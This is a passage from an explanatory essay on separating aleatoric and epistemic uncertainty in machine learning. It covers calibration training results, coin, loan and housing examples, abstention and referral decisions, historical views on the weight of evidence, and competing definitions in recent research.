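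The unknowable questions also limit how good a Brier score can be. A model that guesses at random on them and is perfect on everything else will score 0.047 overall, nearly half of what Claude Opus 4.6 scored. Being right more often makes the score worse if the stated confidence stays at 25 per cent. On the unknowable questions alone, the score rises from 0.1875 with 25 per cent of the answers right to 0.2625 with 40 per cent right.

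### Training confidence on one kind of question

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but the improvement may not carry over to other questions. In *CALIBER* (June 2026), Finlay, Kurien and colleagues trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each model states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering.

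The two statements have different targets. Before reasoning, the model should predict how often it solves the problem, a rate estimated during training from several attempts. These attempts work like repeated labels for the same input, each recording whether the model succeeded. After answering, the target is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 otherwise. In both cases, the reward falls as the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target grows.

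The table gives the ECE for the larger model after three kinds of training. One rewards only right answers, one also rewards confidence stated before reasoning, and CALIBER rewards confidence stated both before reasoning and after answering. CALIBER's ECE is for the confidence stated after answering. GPQA contains difficult science questions, while TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge.

| Test questions | CALIBER's accuracy | Right answers only | Confidence before reasoning | CALIBER |
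|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 81.7% | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 0.400 | 0.190 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.183 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.756 | 0.399 |

On mathematics, the model trained only on confidence before reasoning had almost the same ECE as CALIBER, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence only 51 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for CALIBER. The model had learned little more than its average accuracy on such problems, which was 83 per cent. On SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 5 per cent, its calibration error rose to 0.756.

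CALIBER transferred much better, partly, it seems, because it uses two matched targets. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, ECE rose on all three unfamiliar question sets for both model sizes. But CALIBER's calibration error on SimpleQA was still large. The larger model got 5 per cent of answers right and had an ECE of 0.399, which means its average stated confidence was about 45 per cent if it was overconfident throughout. The smaller model was just as inaccurate but had an ECE of 0.296, so greater size did not improve calibration on these questions.

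## When the distinction changes a decision, and where it blurs

For one bet with fixed payoffs, a single probability is enough to make the decision, without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. If a gambler wins 1 unit on heads and loses 1 unit on tails, the gambler should stake the same amount on the fair coin as on the trick coin, which is equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

The bets do differ if the gambler has to bet repeatedly on the same coin, or can test it first.

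### A hundred bets and one test flip

Suppose the gambler bets on heads 100 times with the same coin. The expected number of wins is 50 for either coin. If $p$ is the coin's probability of heads, which the gambler may not know, the variance of the number of wins in $n$ flips is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{wins})=n\,E[p(1-p)]+n^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

| Coin | Part from noise | Part from ignorance of $p$ | Standard deviation | Chance of losing 50 units or more |
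|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 25 | 0 | 5 wins | below 1 in a million |
| Trick | 0 | 2,500 | 50 wins | 50% |

Noise partly cancels over many flips, but a mistake about $p$ shifts the prediction for every flip in the same direction, so the epistemic part of the variance grows with $n^2$ and the aleatoric part only with $n$.

The same applies to less extreme cases. A lender with 100 independent loans, each with a known default risk of 10 per cent, can expect 10 defaults with a standard deviation of 3. If the loans instead share one unknown risk, equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent, the forecast for each loan is still 10 per cent, but the standard deviation is 5.8. The lender then needs a larger reserve but can't tell this from the individual forecasts.

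The distinction can matter even for a single bet if the gambler may flip the coin once before choosing a side. A test flip of the trick coin shows which side always wins and raises the expected profit from 0 to 1 unit, so it is worth up to 1 unit. A test flip of the fair coin is worth nothing because the expected profit stays at 0.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) builds a general definition on this idea. For a given decision and loss, uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs. This is the variance for squared error and the entropy for log loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the uncertainty is ½ for either coin. Seeing one flip lowers it to 0 for the trick coin but leaves it at ½ for the fair one. How much of the uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on the loss, the learning method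 and the plan for collecting data.

### Abstaining, referring a case and collecting data

If a model can only answer or abstain, its probability of error is again enough to decide. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for abstaining, the model should abstain when its probability of error is above 20 per cent, whatever the reason for the error.

Experiments suggest that separate estimates add little here. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, all with the same type of network. They discarded a growing share of the most uncertain predictions and averaged the accuracy of the rest. Every method scored above 0.91 except a detector built to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and only a few beat an ordinary network's own probabilities. When corrupting the ImageNet photographs had reduced accuracy to below 25 per cent,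 the methods still separated right predictions from wrong ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10 this ability declined along with accuracy, as it did for the cloudy satellite images that Lehmann and colleagues studied.

The value of referring a case to a person, by contrast, depends on whether that person has knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a referral carries a loss of 2, an error carries a loss of 10, and the model gives each of two X-rays a probability of 50 per cent.

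| X-ray | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost with referral |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, so a doctor is also wrong half the time | 5 | 7 |
| Clear to a doctor but not to the model | 5 | 2 |

Only the clear scan is worth referring. In practice, a doctor may also examine the patient or order another scan, which can make an ambiguous scan worth referring too.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, make a similar argument about language models. They object that most methods use uncertainty only to decide whether to reject an answer, when the model could ask the user a question or look something up. They call uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment can reduce it, so an unclear question creates epistemic uncertainty as long as the user is there to explain it. The 2023 method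 that generates clarified versions of a question counts this uncertainty as aleatoric. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues see a contradiction in calling it aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking for clarification.

The distinction is also useful for choosing which examples to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that choosing by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy was usually the better estimate of how far uncertainty would fall in the long run. Their explanation is that mutual information mainly tracks how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters. In simple simulations with exact inference, it estimated this short-run gain more accurately than the long-run fall in uncertainty. The short-run gain matters more here because the choice is usually about the next few labels.

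High epistemic uncertainty does not mean that more of the same data will help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example that amounts to the two coins. All the training data are flips of the fair coin, and the task is to predict the trick coin. Mutual information is 1 bit after ten training flips or a million, but a single flip of the trick coin reduces it to zero.

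In practice, a training set may contain a few relevant examples. If one flip in 10,000 is of the trick coin, 1,000 flips leave an average of 0.90 bits of uncertainty about that coin, and 10,000 flips leave 0.37. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the usual data would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source would. A hospital whose model makes uncertain predictions on images from a new scanner needs labelled images from that scanner, and another 100,000 from the old one may not help.

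### The weight of evidence

The idea that a probability does not show how much evidence is behind it is much older than machine learning. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes gave a chapter to what he called the weight of arguments. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, he wrote, but "it will always increase its 'weight'", because the conclusion then rests on a more substantial basis. He also warned that the weights of two arguments can be compared only in a limited set of cases.

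The physicist E. T. Jaynes described a related property, the stability of a probability under new evidence. In his example, a person might assign a probability of one half both to heads on a penny that has been examined and found to be fair, and to there ever having been life on Mars. Five tails in a row would hardly change the probability of heads on the next toss, while one new fact about Mars could completely change the probability of life there.

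By Bayes' rule, someone whose belief about a coin is as firm as if they had already seen 500 heads and 500 tails will lower the probability of heads from 0.500 to 0.498 after seeing five tails. Someone who initially considers every bias equally likely will also start at 0.500 but will lower it to 0.14.

Epistemic uncertainty can rise even as weight increases. If every bias of a coin is equally likely at first, then after eight heads in a row the probability of another head is 0.90, and the distribution over the coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.09. If the next flip is a tail, the probability of a head falls to 0.82 and the standard deviation rises to 0.11. The extra flip adds weight but makes the bias less certain, because a tail was unlikely given the earlier flips.

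### What calibration gives a decision-maker

A calibrated prediction doesn't include its weight, but it does offer something definite. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty*, explains that people who base a decision only on the prediction can do no better than treat it as the true probability. If action $a$ has a payoff of $u(a,1)$ when the outcome occurs and $u(a,0)$ when it does not, its average payoff over all cases with prediction $q$ is

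$$q\,u(a,1)+(1-q)\,u(a,0)$$

This is the same as if every case had a true probability of $q$.

The condition that they use only the prediction matters. In the earlier example, a model scored 1,000 inputs at 0.90 and was right on 95 per cent of the 900 familiar ones and 45 per cent of the 100 unfamiliar ones. Suppose again that an error costs 10 and that a review, which always finds the right answer, costs 2. Someone who sees only the score should accept every prediction, because the chance of error is 10 per cent and a review pays off only above 20 per cent. The 100 errors then cost 1,000. Someone who can also recognise the unfamiliar inputs should have those reviewed. The reviews cost 200 and the 45 remaining errors cost 450, for a total of 650. So calibration guarantees that taking the score at face value is the best way to use it, but the score alone may still be a poor basis for the decision.

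Hullman also asks why reporting more than one probability is so hard to justify. A point prediction is always sufficient if the standard is the average loss on single outcomes, and a model's report can't be checked against a true second-order distribution because none exists. She still thinks stating epistemic uncertainty has scientific value, for example in communicating beliefs and finding out why a model failed.

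This conclusion is a little too modest. The argument applies to losses on one outcome at a time, but the gambler with 100 bets and the lender with 100 loans face losses that depend on many outcomes together. Repeated labels also make it possible to check a second-order prediction, at least for groups of inputs. A reply under Hullman's post makes this point, citing work on higher-order calibration by Ahdritz and colleagues.

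### Noise depends on the inputs recorded

The true conditional probability $p^*(x)$ is a frequency among cases that share the input $x$, so it depends on what $x$ includes. The boundary between noise and ignorance therefore depends on that too, although the examples so far have treated it as fixed.

Suppose a model predicts whether a home will sell within a month, using only its size and price. Of the homes with a certain size and price, half are in the city centre, where 90 per cent sell within a month, and half are on the outskirts, where 10 per cent do. Without the location, $p^*$ is 0.5 and the noise variance $p^*(1-p^*)$ is 0.25. Adding the location changes $p^*$ to 0.9 or 0.1 and reduces the noise variance to 0.09. More sales records without locations could not have produced this reduction of 0.16. If the data did include the location but the model ignored it, the same 0.16 would be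 grouping loss, which Kull and Flach count as epistemic.

A useful feature reduces noise on average but can increase it in individual cases. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a flat of 1,000 square feet listed for 10 million dollars. Its size and price make it almost certain not to sell. Learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue may raise the probability of a sale to about one half, which makes the outcome far less certain. Suppose ten of 1,000 such listings are penthouses, of which half sell, and about half a per cent of the others sell. Without the location, the noise variance is 0.0099 for every listing. Adding the location raises it to 0.25 for the penthouses but lowers the average over all 1,000 listings to 0.0075.

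The effect is large in real data. *GeoConformal prediction* (2024) compares two models of house prices in Seattle, one of which also received each house's coordinates. Adding the coordinates reduced the estimated uncertainty of the predictions by between 37 and 48 per cent, depending on the region. That figure includes both kinds of uncertainty, and an extra feature can increase the epistemic part because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain, a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data. For the same reason, Azizi and colleagues found that the epistemic part of their intervals for houses in Ames was small with two features and dominant with 80.

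Heiss and colleagues summarise the effects they expect:

| Change | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More labelled examples | falls | stays the same |
| Better prior assumptions | falls | stays the same |
| More features per example | usually rises | falls on average, if the features are useful |
| Less noise in the labels | falls | falls strongly |

They therefore avoid calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" or saying that "more data" reduces epistemic uncertainty, because more data can mean more examples (rows in a table) or more features (columns). Even this distinction depends on what counts as an example. Measuring hospital patients more often adds features and reduces aleatoric uncertainty if each patient is one example, but it adds examples and reduces epistemic uncertainty if each measurement is one example.

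Taken far enough, this reasoning applies to the fair coin too. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin toss could predict the result better than chance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". The paper also adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the chosen variables, categories and type of model are adequate. For example, the developers of a home-sales model that omits location could estimate every probability correctly and still not know that an important variable was missing.

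Uncertainty can change from aleatoric to epistemic while its total stays the same. In an example adapted from Young, someone flips two fair coins out of sight. A gambler predicting coin B would learn nothing from seeing coin A, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. An honest witness then reports that the coins match. The gambler still gives coin B a 50 per cent chance of heads, but the uncertainty is now epistemic because seeing coin A would reveal coin B. The mutual information between the coins has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

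### Conflicting definitions

Stating which inputs are on record removes part of the ambiguity, but researchers also attach different meanings to the same words. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, the 2025 blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues, collects the competing definitions. Applied to the trick coin, several of them disagree:

| Meaning of epistemic uncertainty | Result for the trick coin |
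|---|---|
| How many models still fit the data | Close to zero, because only two biases remain |
| How much the remaining models disagree | The maximum, because one predicts 0 and the other 1 |
| How far the input is from the training data | Depends on how many similar coins the data include |
| Total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty | All of it, because the flips have no noise |
| Whatever the modeller intends to reduce | All of it if the gambler plans a test flip, none otherwise |

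The term "aleatoric uncertainty" is also ambiguous. It can mean the error of the best model in a given class, which includes the error of a straight line fitted to a curve, since no amount of data would remove that error. Defining it as the noise in the outcome at each input excludes the straight line's error, because a more flexible model would remove it.

Chatbots make the boundary harder to draw because they can change their own input. A chatbot can reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants by asking a follow-up question. Once it stops asking, any uncertainty that remains is irreducible for the answer it has to give. Kirchhof and colleagues adapt this example from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote about engineers. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but they ask researchers who use them to say exactly what they mean and which task an estimate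 should help with.

Young shows that two of the most common definitions of epistemic uncertainty cannot both be right. One defines it as mutual information, and the other as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. For a model trained only on flips of the fair coin, all the uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic by the first definition and none is by the second.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

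Even with agreed definitions, the usual estimates may fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy split to 12 methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked images in a similar order. Their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10.

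Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is expected, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data, so a model should also have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. To see how much this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues compared epistemic estimates with the disagreement between human annotators. These two correlated at 0.45 at most, so the rest of the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates must come mainly from the methods.

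Part of the cause may be the softmax function. Suppose there are two classes and the members of an ensemble disagree equally about the logit of every input, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For small disagreements, the mutual information in natural units is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,q(1-q)\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

The epistemic estimate is 0.005 at a prediction of 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.95. The aleatoric estimate is also highest at 0.5 and falls towards 0 and 1. The two estimates would therefore rank all inputs in the same order, even though the members' logits are equally spread out for every input.

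Mucsányi and colleagues obtained a better pair of estimates by combining an ordinary network's entropy with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The correlation between the two was only 0.15. A low correlation proves little by itself, since random numbers would also produce one, but each estimate had some success at its own task. The distance was the best of all the methods at recognising slightly corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement, which the entropy did reflect to some extent. However, the distance had an unfair advantage because it was the only method trained on corruptions of the same strength, and its lead disappeared at the next strength.

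These results come from two image datasets and networks trained on plenty of data, which may have little epistemic uncertainty left to detect. They are still a good reason not to assume that the two numbers from an entropy split measure different things.

### Saying what can change

Some researchers think the field should replace the distinction. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two terms are too few to describe everything researchers care about, including a model's uncertainty, how far new data would reduce it, the model's accuracy and the spread of the outcomes. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes judging forecasts through betting instead. No set of bets at a reliable forecaster's prices should be sure to win, and a sceptic who bets against the forecaster should not be able to profit.

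Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier replied in 2026 that the distinction is meaningful and indispensable. As Alamri and colleagues summarise their argument, the critics have found flaws in particular mathematical frameworks, not in the distinction itself. Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what can be changed in a given setting, such as the number of examples, the features or the type of model. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another without contradiction.

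This reply is convincing about the concept. The unknown location of a home causes epistemic uncertainty for a company that can look it up and aleatoric uncertainty for one that can't, and each company can describe its situation precisely. But the reply doesn't justify the common practice of computing mutual information and assuming that more training data will reduce it. Young points out that anyone who defends "reducible" as "reducible by some data" has accepted that it matters which data. Critics and defenders therefore agree on much of the substance and disagree mainly about whether the old terms are still helpful.

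Alamri and colleagues take a position in between. They would keep the terms but always name the resource, such as data or model capacity, that is supposed to change the uncertainty. They prefer "change" to "reduce" because an overconfident model should become less certain as it learns. In one of their simulations, neural networks trained on few examples were more confident than the true probabilities justified. With more data, their uncertainty rose until it matched that of the true probabilities, and their predictions moved closer to the truth.
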